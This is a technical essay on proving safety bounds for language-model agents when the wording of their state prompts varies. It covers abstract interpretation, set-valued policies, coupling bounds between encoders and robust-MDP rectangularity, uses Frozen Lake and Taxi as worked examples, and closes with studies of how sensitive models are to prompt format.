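A proof about all renderings needs a relation with decidable membership, which means that some program, given any state and any text, always stops and correctly answers whether the text is a rendering of the state. The program D provides this, but a definition such as "all texts that mean the agent is in cell 6" does not. For example, a text could say that the agent is in cell 6 if an attached program adds one to every number it receives, and in cell 10 otherwise. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it adds one to every number it receives, so no algorithm can decide which of these texts place the agent in cell 6.

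A designer might want to exclude such a prompt because nobody would write it, or because it only implies the position. To do so, the designer has to say which forms of description count, and this replaces "all texts with this meaning" with a narrower rule. Ordinary texts also need such a rule, because readers disagree about what "row 1" and "low" mean.

Restricting the language can make questions of meaning decidable. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025) defines five fragments of English by pairing sentence templates with logical formulas. In each fragment, a program can decide whether a set of sentences can all be true together, and therefore whether one sentence follows from others. No program can do this for first-order logic as a whole. The test is easy for sentences like "Every artist is a beekeeper", but it can take exponential time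 in the worst case once the fragment includes sentences like "Every carpenter admires some writer".

Structured formats such as JSON records make the test even simpler. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of how agents represent their environments in text, notes that free-form descriptions do little to ensure consistency and completeness, while an explicit schema is easier to verify.

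The criterion a proof can use is therefore recovery by a fixed program, D. Readers can still check, on a sample of texts, whether D interprets them as people do. The reward criterion can't replace D, because it applies to an encoder as a whole and doesn't determine which state a single text describes.

A set of texts can be infinite even when membership in it is decidable. If D ignores extra spaces, "pos=6" has infinitely many renderings. No tool can send them all to the model, so the proof needs a finite set or another way to cover the infinite one, such as a grammar. A proof can also cover a larger set with decidable membership, rather than exactly the texts that share a meaning. It then covers every paraphrase in that set, including those that nobody has identified as paraphrases.

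## What abstraction theory requires of a proof that covers many texts

Proving a property for a larger but simpler set is the basic method of abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The theory gives conditions under which this simplification is safe. They apply to sets of texts as well as sets of numbers, but numbers are easier to start with.

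### An example with intervals

Suppose a program computes y = 2x − 1, where x is 1, 3 or 7, and an analyser has to prove that y is positive. It could try all three values, but a variable in a real program can have billions. The analyser can instead keep only the smallest and largest values of x, as the interval [1, 7]. Applying the formula to both ends gives [1, 13] for y, and every number in this interval is positive. The interval is an over-approximation, meaning it includes every value y can have and possibly others. Because it includes 3, the analyser can't prove that y is never 3, although this is true.

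The set {1, 3, 7} is a concrete object and the interval [1, 7] is an abstract one. The abstraction function α maps a set of numbers to the smallest interval around it, so α({1, 3, 7}) = [1, 7]. The concretisation function γ maps an interval to all the whole numbers in it, so γ([1, 7]) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. As Baldan, Bruni and colleagues (2025), in *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, define it, the two functions form a Galois connection if, for every concrete c and abstract a,

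α(c) ≤ a exactly when c ≤ γ(a).

Here ≤ means "lies inside" on both sides. For instance, the interval [1, 7] lies inside [0, 10], and the numbers 1, 3 and 7 lie between 0 and 10.

*Constructive Galois Connections* (Darais and Van Horn, 2015) gives an equivalent pair of conditions. The first, c ≤ γ(α(c)), means that abstraction never loses a real value. The second, α(γ(a)) ≤ a, means that abstraction adds no more than it has to. An α that turned every set of small numbers into [−100, 100] would satisfy only the first.

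The analyser also needs an abstract version f♯ of each operation f in the program. This version is sound if α(f(c)) ≤ f♯(α(c)) for every c, so that the abstract result always includes the real one. It is complete if the two sides are always equal. The rule for 2x − 1 is complete, since [1, 13] is the smallest interval around the real values 1, 5 and 13. (It still can't exclude 3, but no interval around these values can.)

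The usual rule for subtraction is sound but incomplete. If x lies in [1, 7], the rule computes x − x as [1, 7] − [1, 7] = [−6, 6], although the result is always 0. If the program then divides by x − x + 1, the analyser warns of a division by zero that can't happen. This false alarm would disappear if the programmer wrote 0 in place of x − x. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) note in *Elusive but Coverable* that the precision of an analysis depends on how the code is written, and that soundness holds by construction while completeness is rare.

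Designers of verification tools usually accept this trade. No tool can automatically decide, for every program, whether it is correct. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) therefore says a tool can give up full automation, coverage of some kinds of programs, or completeness. It doesn't list soundness as an option, because an unsound tool can declare an incorrect program correct.

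### Texts and the states they may describe

The same definitions work for renderings. Nobody appears to have published this application, but each step follows from the definitions.

The program D from the previous section returns at most one state for each text. Under this D, the Taxi prompts that Gross and colleagues used don't count as renderings, because they leave out the passenger and so fit several states. A proof about a system that uses such texts needs a D that returns the set D(t) of all states that the text t may describe. These states are the readings of t, and the pair (s, t) is in R exactly when s is a reading of t. A text is legible if it has at least one reading.

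The concrete objects are now sets W of legible texts, and the abstract objects are sets X of states.

- α(W) is the set of all states that some text in W may describe.
- γ(X) is the set of all legible texts whose readings all lie in X.

The proof that they form a Galois connection takes two lines:

α(W) ⊆ X means that every reading of every text in W lies in X.
This holds exactly when every text in W belongs to γ(X), which means W ⊆ γ(X).

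The restriction to legible texts is necessary because a text without readings adds nothing to α(W). Without the restriction, α(W) could lie inside X even if W contained a text outside γ(X).

In the frozen lake, a prompt might give the position as "pos=6", as "row 1, column 2, counting from zero", or as "row 1, column 2" with no explanation of how to count. The first two texts can only mean cell 6. The third could mean cell 6 or, if counting starts from one, cell 1, so α maps it to {1, 6}. The set γ({6}) therefore contains the first two texts but not the third, which belongs to γ(X) only if X includes both cells.

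### The set-valued policy

For each state s, let G(s) be the set of all actions that the system takes under some admitted rendering of s:

G(s) = { O(f(t)) : (s, t) is in R }.

If the model's reply to one of these renderings is unreadable, G(s) includes the parser's default action.

For each cell s, a proof must collect the model's actions for every text that can describe s, not only for those in γ({s}), which can describe only s. For example, a user in cell 6 may send the bare "row 1, column 2", which can also describe cell 1. Suppose a model follows the best policy from earlier on all clear texts, with a 3/17 risk of falling into a hole, but reads the bare text as cell 1 and answers UP, which is the best move there but dangerous in cell 6. If the user always describes cell 6 with the bare text, the risk from the start is 2/7, or about 0.29. The texts in γ({6}) give only the action LEFT,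 so a proof based on them would wrongly limit the risk to 3/17. The correct sets are G(6) = {LEFT, UP} and G(1) = {UP}.

In Taxi, γ({s}) is empty for every state s, because no prompt identifies the passenger's situation. A proof that used only the texts in γ({s}) would have no actions to examine, even though the taxi still acts.

The ambiguous texts are missing because γ(X) contains only texts that *must* describe a state in X. Safety depends on every text that *may* describe s, and we can still find these by applying γ to all the other states. A text may describe s exactly when it is legible and not in γ(S ∖ {s}), the set of texts that can describe only states other than s.

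### A bound for every encoder

Let M_G be the MDP that has the same states and probabilities as the original but allows only the actions in G(s) in each state s. For any encoder I, the action O(f(I(s))) is in G(s) by definition. The chain that I induces is therefore one of the chains that M_G allows, and its risk can't exceed the highest risk in M_G. Write m(s) for this highest risk from state s. It follows the earlier equations for h with a maximum added:

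m(s) = max Σ Tr(s, a)(s′) · m(s′), with the maximum over the actions a in G(s) and the sum over the next states s′.

For a good outcome, such as reaching the frisbee, the guarantee is the minimum probability instead. In the example with the bare text, the maximum risk is 2/7 and the minimum chance of reaching the frisbee is 5/7.

The tool that builds the chain would need only a small change. In each new state, it would send every admitted rendering to the model, collect the actions in G(s), and add the transitions for all of them. Storm can then compute the maximum and minimum of the result. Two templates on the lake require at most 22 relevant prompts, which would still take up to about five and a half hours at DeepSeek-R1's pace of 15 minutes per prompt.

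COOL-MC already supports the model-checking part of this for numeric policies. Gross describes a taxi that has no exact fuel sensor and can't tell fuel levels 8, 9 and 10 apart. COOL-MC turns the trained policy into a "permissive policy", which allows every action the original takes at any of these levels, and computes best-case and worst-case probabilities from the resulting MDP. In the terms used here, each of the three fuel levels is a text with three readings.

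Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) study set-valued policies, which they call "multi-strategies", in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*. A multi-strategy is sound for a property if the property holds whichever allowed actions the controller takes. In their example, a robot may start by going south or east. One route takes 3.5 moves on average and the other takes 5, so the multi-strategy is sound for "at most 5 moves on average" but would not be for "at most 4". They design these sets to leave a controller as many options as possible. With renderings, the model's answers determine the options, and whoever writes the text chooses among them.

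The bound also holds if the wording changes at every step, at random or in response to earlier moves. Dräger and colleagues note that, for reachability, if a history-dependent choice violates a bound, some memoryless choice does too. The bound therefore covers the taxi between two gas stations. M_G allows both north and south in each cell, so it includes the back-and-forth trip that empties the tank, and the maximum probability of running out of fuel is 1.

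Some encoder always reaches the maximum, namely one that maps each state s to a rendering that leads to the riskiest action in G(s). *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) contains a similar result for numeric controllers. If an adversary may replace each observation with another from a fixed set, finding the worst adversary against a fixed policy is the same as finding an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) proves that a deterministic adversary can maximize safety costs. The adversaries in both papers report false states, whereas a writer who chooses among renderings can cause harm with true descriptions.

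### Mixed templates and false alarms

The worst encoder may be one that nobody would use. If the deployed code uses a single template, the taxi goes north all the way or south all the way and never runs out of fuel. M_G gives a probability of 1 for running out because it treats each state separately and ignores which actions belong to the same template. Darais and Van Horn call the general form of this loss the "independent attributes" abstraction, which replaces a set of pairs with the set of first parts and the set of second parts. For the taxi, the pairs (north, north) and (south, south) are replaced by {north, south} for the first part and {north, south} for the second, which also allows (north, south) and (south, north).

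A designer can fix this by adding the template's number to the state. The initial number is left unspecified, but it never changes afterwards, so the MDP contains only the two consistent policies, and the maximum probability of running out of fuel falls from 1 to 0. This result is valid only if the code never switches templates.

Baldan and colleagues remove false alarms in a comparable way. In their example, whenever a traffic light is green, the car is driving at the next step. Their first abstraction groups the green states with a state where the light is yellow and the car is still driving. The car can stop after yellow, so the analysis raises a false alarm about green. Adding a separate abstract element for the green states removes the false alarm.

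### Why one encoder proves less

An encoder picks one action from each G(s). The resulting chain is an under-approximation of M_G: it contains only behaviour that M_G allows, but may leave some out. The risk for one encoder is therefore a lower bound on the maximum risk. If Storm computes a risk of 0 under the "pos=" template, the maximum over all encoders can still be anything from 0 to 1.

A violation under one encoder rules out a guarantee for any set that includes that encoder. Llama 3.2's agent fell into a hole with probability 0.97 under one template, so no proof can show that its risk stays below 0.2 for every encoder in a set that includes this template. For this reason, Baldan and colleagues combine over- and under-approximations. The over-approximation can prove that no violation exists, and any violation in the under-approximation is real.

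Testing several templates doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an engineer sends the model 20 of the 1,000 admitted renderings of each state and builds an MDP from the answers. The maximum covers every mixture of these 20 wordings, but it is only a lower limit for all 1,000, because one of the other 980 might lead to a new action. For a sound proof, the engineer has to query the model on every admitted text or compute a set that is guaranteed to include G(s). Some neural-network verifiers can compute such a set for limited sets of inputs.

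### When one encoder is enough

If every G(s) has exactly one element, all encoders give the same policy and the same chain, so a proof for one encoder holds for all. This condition is invariance, and it is necessary and sufficient for completeness.

Let F(W) be the set of actions that the system takes on the texts in W, and let G(X) be the union of G(s) over all s in X. Soundness requires F(W) ⊆ G(α(W)). This always holds because every text in W has some reading s, and G(s) contains the system's action on that text. Completeness requires F(W) = G(α(W)) for every W. If W contains a single text t, the left side has one element, O(f(t)), so G(s) can't contain any other action for any reading s of t. Completeness therefore implies invariance. Conversely, if each G(s) has one element, that element is the action for every rendering of s, so the two sides are equal for every W.

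For a proof about one encoder to cover the others, the model's action must be invariant to wording only in the states that the first encoder's chain reaches. Under every encoder, the agent starts in the same state and takes the same action there, so it has the same possible next states, and the same holds at each later step. For Mistral on Frozen Lake, the chain reaches only cells 0 to 3. If the model answers UP to every admitted rendering of these four cells, the agent never falls into a hole under any encoder, whatever the model answers in other cells.

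Ambiguous texts can prevent an invariant model from playing optimally. If R includes the bare "row 1, column 2", which cells 1 and 6 share, the model has to take the same action in both cells, but no move is best in both.

A safety bound can also hold without invariance. If one wording leads the agent to choose LEFT in cell 6 and another leads it to choose RIGHT, the two policies differ, but both moves are equally risky and the maximum stays at 3/17.

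### How loose the bound can be

The table shows the maximum risk from the start when the model follows the best policy everywhere except in the cells listed.

| Actions that some wording can produce | Maximum risk of falling into a hole |
|---|---|
| LEFT in cell 6 | 3/17 (about 0.18) |
| LEFT or RIGHT in cell 6 | 3/17 (about 0.18) |
| LEFT or UP in cell 6 | 2/7 (about 0.29) |
| any action in cell 6 | 3/10 |
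| any action in every cell | 1 |

In the last row, M_G is the original MDP, and the bound is true but useless. It would be the same for any model, so we can obtain it without querying one. Darais and Van Horn give a simpler example of a sound but useless result, an analyser that should determine whether a number is even or odd but always returns "even or odd".

Random sampling can push G(s) towards this extreme. If the software samples the model's replies, G(s) must include every action with positive probability, and a language model usually gives every action name some probability. A useful bound of this kind therefore requires either a deterministic f or a model of the environment that includes the probabilities of the answers.

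Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, provide a real example of both tight and loose bounds, with different neural networks in place of different wordings. They trained 100 networks on the same data to drive a taxi through five jobs, and 82 of them produced the same chain, completing all five jobs with probability 1. They then tested five of these 82 on longer tasks. The networks' probability of success ranged from 0 to 1 with seven jobs and was 0 for all five networks with ten jobs. A permissive policy that allowed any action chosen by at least one of the five still had a success probability of 1 with ten jobs.

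That last figure is the best case, which is useful to a designer who can choose among the allowed actions. If someone else chooses, the worst case matters, and it must be 0 because the permissive policy allows following any one of the five networks. The policy therefore guarantees nothing for ten jobs, although its MDP has only 6,209 states, compared with 72,064 in the full MDP. For five jobs, the networks agree in every state they reach, so the best and worst cases are both 1.

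Over-approximation can be precise enough for practical use. Urban and Miné report that Astrée, an analyser for aviation software, checks C programs of up to a few million lines with very few false alarms, using more than 40 kinds of abstraction for different aspects of the code. For language-model policies, the designer can also change the rendering relation R. Removing a text from R cannot enlarge G(s), so the maximum risk cannot rise. In the example with the bare "row 1, column 2", requiring users to state how they count lowers the bound from 2/7 to 3/17. In the taxi example, the best and worst cases also moved closer together when the sensor confused fewer fuel levels.

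## When a guarantee carries over to another encoding

Some deployers don't need a bound that covers every admitted text. For example, an engineer may have a certificate for the "pos=6" template and plan to switch to coordinates while keeping the same model, parser and grid. Call the verified encoder I and the new one J. If the model chooses a different action under J than under I in some state, the possible damage depends on how likely the agent is to reach that state. Storm can compute that probability from the chain it already has.

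### When two encoders agree

If O(f(I(s))) = O(f(J(s))) in every state s that the agent can reach under I, then the two induced chains are identical and so have the same properties.

As the previous section explained, the agent then reaches the same states under both encoders and takes the same actions there, so each finite path has the same probability in both chains. These probabilities determine the probability of every path property, meaning anything true or false of a whole run, such as "the agent eventually falls into a hole".

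To check this condition, the engineer sends J's prompt once for each reachable state in the finished chain and compares the actions, without running Storm again. Mistral on Frozen Lake requires four prompts. A model that follows the best policy requires 11, because the other three states in its chain come after the agent's last move and need no prompt. The model can phrase its reply differently under J, as long as the parser extracts the same action.

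The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In cell 6, for example, LEFT and RIGHT are equally risky. But if J changes LEFT to RIGHT there, the probability of falling into the hole at cell 7 rises from 0 to 3/17, so a certificate about that hole would no longer hold. Agreement in every reachable state protects all properties, including those not yet specified.

### When they disagree in some states

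Let D be the disagreement set, the states in which I and J lead the model to different actions. Write P_I(φ) for the probability of a path property φ under I, and P_I(F D) for the probability that the agent ever enters D. Then

|P_I(φ) − P_J(φ)| ≤ P_I(F D).

The proof uses two agents that begin in the starting state, one using I and the other J, with the same random draws deciding how both slip. Outside D they take the same action and slip the same way, so they move together and either enter D at the same moment or never enter it. If they never enter it, their paths are identical and φ has the same truth value for both. The truth value of φ can therefore differ only in runs that enter D, which have probability P_I(F D).

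Mathematicians call this use of shared random draws a coupling. Cryptographers use a similar argument to compare two procedures that behave identically until a certain failure occurs.

Suppose Storm has certified a risk of 0.18 under I, and the agent enters D with probability 0.10. The risk under J is then between 0.08 and 0.28. If the risk must be at most 0.2, the certificate for I does not show that the system meets this requirement under J, although it may still do so.

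This range is wider than necessary because its two ends rest on incompatible assumptions. A risk of 0.08 is possible only if every run that enters D ends in a hole under I, and a risk of 0.28 only if none does. Storm can compute the probability x of falling into a hole under I without entering D first, written P(¬D U water). The risk under J lies between x and x + 0.10. If x is 0.12, for example, the range is 0.12 to 0.22. The upper end is the probability of reaching either a hole or D, so Storm can compute it by treating every state in D as a hole.

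*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) uses almost the same construction in a well-known result about learning. Its algorithm explores an unknown environment and keeps a list of states it has visited often enough to estimate their transitions well. In the algorithm's internal model, every transition that leaves these known states goes to a single absorbing state with no reward. The proof divides the best policy's runs into those that stay among the known states and those that leave. If leaving out the unknown states lowers the policy's return by more than α, the runs that leave must have probability at least α/G, where G is the largest possible return. Unknown states that the policy rarely reaches therefore have little effect on its return, and the same is true of rarely reached states where two wordings disagree.

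The bound is fairly loose on the frozen lake. Suppose a model follows the best policy under I, and J changes its answer only in cell 6. The total risk under I is 3/17. All falls happen from cell 6, where the risk is 8/17, so the agent reaches that cell with probability 3/8. Since the agent can't fall in without visiting cell 6, x is 0, and the risk under J is at most 3/8, or 0.375. The actual maximum is 0.3. The bound is higher because it counts every visit to cell 6 as a fall, while even the worst action there leaves the agent a chance to escape.

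If J is a single template, the engineer could simply run the whole tool on it and get the exact risk. The bound is more useful when nobody can list the texts. Suppose the code uses the verified template everywhere except in cell 6, where it asks a person to describe the situation. The proof makes no assumption about the actions inside D, so the risk is at most 3/8 whatever the person writes, and even if they write something different on every visit. (It does assume that the person's text is not carried over into later prompts.)

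### A small chance of a change at every step

When people or other models write the text, the wording can be new at every step and in every state. Assume that, whatever has happened so far, the next text changes the model's action with probability at most ε compared with I. For any property that is settled within T steps, the probability then differs from its value under I by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

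This also follows from the coupling of the two agents. If they have stayed together so far, they stay together through the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore stay together through all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T.

With ε = 1% and T = 50, the bound is about 39.5%. A certified 50-step risk of 0.18 then guarantees only that the risk under the other encoding is at most about 0.58. Guaranteeing a risk below 0.20 would require an ε of about 0.04%, or one changed action in roughly 2,500 decisions.

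The result is closely related to the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in the same paper. By that lemma, a policy earns nearly the same in two environments if their transition probabilities and rewards are close enough. A new wording changes the action rather than the environment, but it has the same kind of effect on the chain, since at most a share ε of the probability moves to other next states.

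Adding an error of 1% per step gives a limit of 50% after 50 steps and 200% after 200 steps, and 200% is meaningless as a limit on a probability. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces this problem to the usual proof, which lets the same amount of probability go wrong at every step, even after most of it has already gone wrong. The paper instead tracks the overlap, which is the probability the two chains still share. At least (1 − ε)^t of it remains after t steps, so with ε = 1% the limit after 200 steps is 86.6%.

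The difference is also large for rewards. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and each later step counts 1% less than the one before, so that the total is at most 100. With ε = 1% and identical rewards, the older bound allows the total to change by 99, while Lobel and Parr's allows about 50. They also show that no better bound is possible from ε alone, by constructing two environments whose totals differ by exactly the amount their bound allows. In one, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of dropping into a state with no reward.

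Frozen Lake episodes vary in length, but their average length is enough to bound the change in risk. If an episode takes τ decisions under I, the probability that no action changes is at least (1 − ε)^τ. Because this function is convex in τ, its average is at least (1 − ε) raised to the average of τ. The best policy makes an average of 828/17 ≈ 49 decisions, so a 1% chance of a changed action at each step can alter the risk by at most about 39 percentage points.

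For the agent that moves UP in the top row forever, the average is infinite and the bound is 1. The risk can be that high, as in the earlier example of occasional LEFT replies in cell 1.

The argument so far uses the highest value of ε in any state. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version of the simulation lemma that averages the mismatch over the states the policy visits. The equivalent for wording multiplies the chance of a changed action in each state by the expected number of decisions there, then adds up the results. Under the best policy, the agent makes 9/17 of a decision in cell 6 on average. If the wording matters only in this cell and changes the action 1% of the time, the risk can change by at most 0.53 percentage points.

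A test that reports only an average rate therefore doesn't give ε. An average of 1% across the 11 cells could mean 1% in each, or 11% in one cell and 0% in the others.

Small deviations can also do great damage in larger tasks, although the clearest evidence comes from changes to the model, not the text. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) nearly wiped out an agent's performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, by removing 20% of the channels in certain layers. They note that such pruning is mostly harmless in single-turn tasks, but that one wrong action early on can derail a long task. Pruning may change far more than 1% of the actions, so the experiment doesn't test the formula.

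### Two safe encoders and an unsafe mixture

So far, one encoder has served as the reference. An engineer might instead verify I and J separately and then allow both, but this can fail if the wording alternates between them, as with the taxi between two gas stations. A smaller made-up environment, with four states and deterministic moves, shows how much the risk can vary.

| State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to |
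|---|---|---|
| s₀ (start) | s₁ | goal |
| s₁ | goal | hole |

The model always chooses a when the text comes from I and b when it comes from J. The agent reaches the goal through s₁ under I and directly under J. Both encoders pass verification with a risk of 0.

The agent falls into the hole only if it receives I's text in s₀ and J's text in s₁. How likely this is depends on who chooses the encoder and when.

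| Choice of encoder | Probability of falling into the hole |
|---|---|
| I for the whole episode | 0 |
| J for the whole episode | 0 |
| one coin toss at the start of the episode | 0 |
| a new coin toss at every step | 1/4 |
| an adversary at every step | 1 |

Some cases fall in between. If a coin toss chooses the first encoder and the system then switches with probability p before the next step, the risk is p/2, or 0.5% when p = 1%.

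J's certificate is correct, but the tool never examined s₁ under J because the agent doesn't reach that state. The model's answer there is fatal, but it has no effect until some other text leads the agent to s₁. Querying only reachable states keeps the method of Gross and colleagues computationally feasible, but it leaves states like s₁ unchecked, which matters when somebody wants to combine two results.

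Verifying I takes two prompts, for s₀ and s₁, and verifying J takes one, for s₀. A proof that covers switching builds the MDP from the set-valued policy and needs all four combinations of state and encoder. The separate verifications omit the fourth query, J's text in s₁, and its answer reveals the gap in their coverage. Certificates for a thousand templates could have the same gap, since each covers only the states that its own template leads to.

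The disagreement bound doesn't help here either. The encoders disagree in s₀, so the agent enters D with probability 1, and the bound allows any risk under J. I's certificate doesn't imply that J is safe, although J happens to be.

This could happen when a company introduces a new prompt gradually, with half of its servers using the old template and half the new one. If each request goes to a random server, the encoder changes at random within an episode, and neither certificate covers the system. If the company keeps each episode on the server where it started, each episode uses one verified encoder throughout, and the higher of the two certified risks is a valid bound.

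Keeping one wording per episode can also help when templates are chosen at random and some of them are bad. Suppose that, in each cell of the frozen lake, at most 1% of the templates change the model's action. Then at most 11% of the templates change it in at least one of the 11 cells, so choosing one template per episode alters the risk by at most 11 percentage points, however long the episode lasts. With a new template at every step, the limit was about 39 percentage points.

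### What robust MDPs call rectangularity

Researchers have studied the same distinction for more than twenty years in robust Markov decision processes (MDPs), where the uncertainty is about the environment. The transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set, and an imaginary opponent called "nature" picks the worst ones. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call such a set s-rectangular if nature's options in one state don't depend on what it picks in another. The set is (s,a)-rectangular if nature's options for one action also don't depend on what it picks for another action in the same state.

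For a fixed language model, whoever writes the text has the role of nature. Each rendering leads to an action, and the action determines the transition probabilities. If the writer can choose any rendering in each state, the set of possible chains is rectangular. The two kinds of rectangularity coincide here because the agent has no choices left to make. In the four-state example, the set contains all four combinations of actions in s₀ and s₁, including the fatal one, a followed by b. If the writer must use one template throughout, only two combinations remain, a in both states or b in both, and the set is no longer rectangular.

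*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) gives an example of how a rectangular model can be too pessimistic. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The probability of red is 1/3, whatever the proportion of blue to green.

A rectangular model lets nature choose one proportion for the announcement and another for the final colour. If all 60 unknown balls are green, the ball is not green with probability 1/3. If all 60 are blue, a ball that isn't green is red with probability 1/3. The model allows nature to combine these two cases, so red can have probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which is impossible with a single urn. A fixed template is like the urn because one choice at the start determines what happens at every later step.

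Rectangularity depends on whether the adversary can choose probabilities independently for each state, rather than on whether its choice changes over time. Iyengar distinguishes a dynamic adversary, who can pick new probabilities on each visit to a state, from a static one, who must pick the same probabilities every time the agent takes the same action there. He proves that both can do the same amount of harm to a policy that doesn't change over time. In the four-state example, the agent never visits a state twice, so a static adversary can also assign I's text to s₀ and J's text to s₁ and cause harm with probability 1. This adversary uses a fixed encoder, but one that nobody has verified. Using the same template in both states protects the agent because it links the choice of text in one state to the choice in the other.

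Many papers still use rectangular sets because they simplify the calculations. The equation for m(s), the highest risk from state s, takes a separate maximum in each state, which is valid only if the choices are independent. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), such state-by-state methods can in general handle only rectangular sets. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui consider a model in which nature chooses only once. They find this game hard to solve, so they compute an upper bound by letting nature choose again at each step. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes a similar reason from the published version of Iyengar's paper: finding the best policy against a static adversary is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is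 known.

Verifying a language model can be much easier than this, because the policy already exists and doesn't have to be optimized. A short list of templates corresponds to what Suilen and colleagues call a multi-environment MDP, a finite set of MDPs with the same states and actions, from which nature picks one at the start. The engineer can run the model checker once per template and take the highest risk. This needs no more queries than the rectangular bound, since it skips the states that a template never reaches, and the result is exact for a system that never switches templates. But the list can grow quickly, since twenty independent yes-or-no formatting choices give more than a million templates.

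Iyengar suggests choosing between the two models by comparing how quickly conditions change with how soon the agent returns to a state. In a road network, traffic may have shifted by the time a driver comes back to the same junction, so independent choices are reasonable. In a fast data network, conditions may hardly have changed. The same comparison applies to wording. A person who describes cell 6 twice in one minute will probably use similar words, so the rectangular bound may be too strict. If the second description comes from another person or a different tool, there is little reason to expect the same wording.

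## How much models' choices change with wording and format

The bounds in the previous section depend on how often a new wording changes the model's action. Most experiments on wording measure this only indirectly, by comparing a model's accuracy on a set of questions, or an agent's success rate on a set of tasks, under two or more prompts.

FormatSpread, a method from 2024, measures how accuracy changes when only details of a prompt's format vary, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that the largest gap in accuracy between two equivalent formats was 76 percentage points, though this is an extreme case. It also cites measurements on the Llama 2 chat models, in which accuracy varied slightly more between prompts at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The best and worst prompts for the larger model were 45 points apart.

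Changing a single character in a prompt can change a model's score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 characters as the separator between the worked examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 to 29 points for three small open models. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". However, the standard deviation across the 30 characters was under 9 points, so most gave fairly similar scores.

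Newer models can still be sensitive to wording and format, although the evidence is patchier. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell if contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With worked examples in the prompt, the model answered "yes" 98.7% of the time and was right in 53.9% of 154 cases. Without the examples, it was right in 92.9%. Removing the examples also removes information, so this isn't purely a change of wording. *AlienBench* (2026) is closer to a test of wording alone. It used six wordings of a request to imagine a creature on another planet. Claude Opus 5.5's average novelty score was between 3.80 and 4.50 with five of the wordings and 6.57 with the sixth. However, this was a creative writing task, which has many good answers, and no action depended on the model's choice.

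### What an average can hide

A model's answers can change between wordings even when its accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model on the frozen lake follows the best policy from earlier in 10 of the 11 cells under each of two wordings. With the first wording, its one mistake is UP in cell 6, and the risk of falling into a hole is 2/7, or about 0.29. With the second, its one mistake is LEFT in cell 8. The agent slides up and down the left edge until it slips into the hole at cell 12, so the risk is 1. The accuracy is 91% with both wordings, and the disagreement set contains cells 6 and 8.

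Suppose each question has one right answer, and a model has accuracies a and b under two wordings. Its answers then differ on at least |a − b| and at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the questions. If both accuracies are 90%, the answers may differ on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the questions.

Sadrieh's measurements suggest that such hidden changes are common. Across four models, the interaction between the phrasing and the specific example explained 54% of the variability in per-example results on average. It explained more than 70% on two tasks, one about whether a statement follows from a text and one about word meanings. A given phrasing was rarely the best or the worst on every example, so an engineer usually can't solve the problem by picking one phrasing. It helped on some examples and hurt on others, and these effects partly cancel in the average.

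These changes don't cancel in the same way for an agent. A better answer in cell 3 can't make up for choosing LEFT in cell 8, because the agent falls in before it reaches cell 3.

### Agents that have learned one format

Aissi and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning in two text games and then changed the format of the prompt. In BabyAI-Text, the agent walks around a grid and handles objects. TWC-Medium is the house-tidying game described earlier, with two or three misplaced objects in one room. The prompts used the same four formulations introduced earlier: separate lines, another order, tags, and prose.

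These agents choose from a list of possible actions rather than writing free text. The program computes the probability that the model gives to the text of each action, adjusts for the text's length, and turns the results into a probability for each action. Every choice is therefore valid, and parsing errors can't occur.

Two small Flan-T5 models trained only on the first formulation succeeded in more than 90% of TWC-Medium games with that formulation. The best success rate before training was 45%. But success fell by more than 30% when the researchers switched to prose in TWC-Medium or to tags in BabyAI-Text. The result for tags is easier to interpret because the prose prompt also contains extra advice, though that advice should have helped, if anything.

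The problem also appeared in two larger models, again trained only on separate lines. The table gives their success rates in TWC-Medium.

| Model | Separate lines | Reordered | Tags | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 2.7 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Prose was the worst format for Flan-T5 and the best of the three new formats for Llama, so a ranking of formats from one model may not hold for another.

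Aissi and colleagues also compared the vectors that three of the models use to represent prompts internally. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower the more their directions differ. Prompts describing different states in the same format had a similarity of about 0.99, while prompts describing the same state in different formats averaged only about 0.4 to 0.55. The vectors clustered by format much more than by content, and training on one format hardly changed this.

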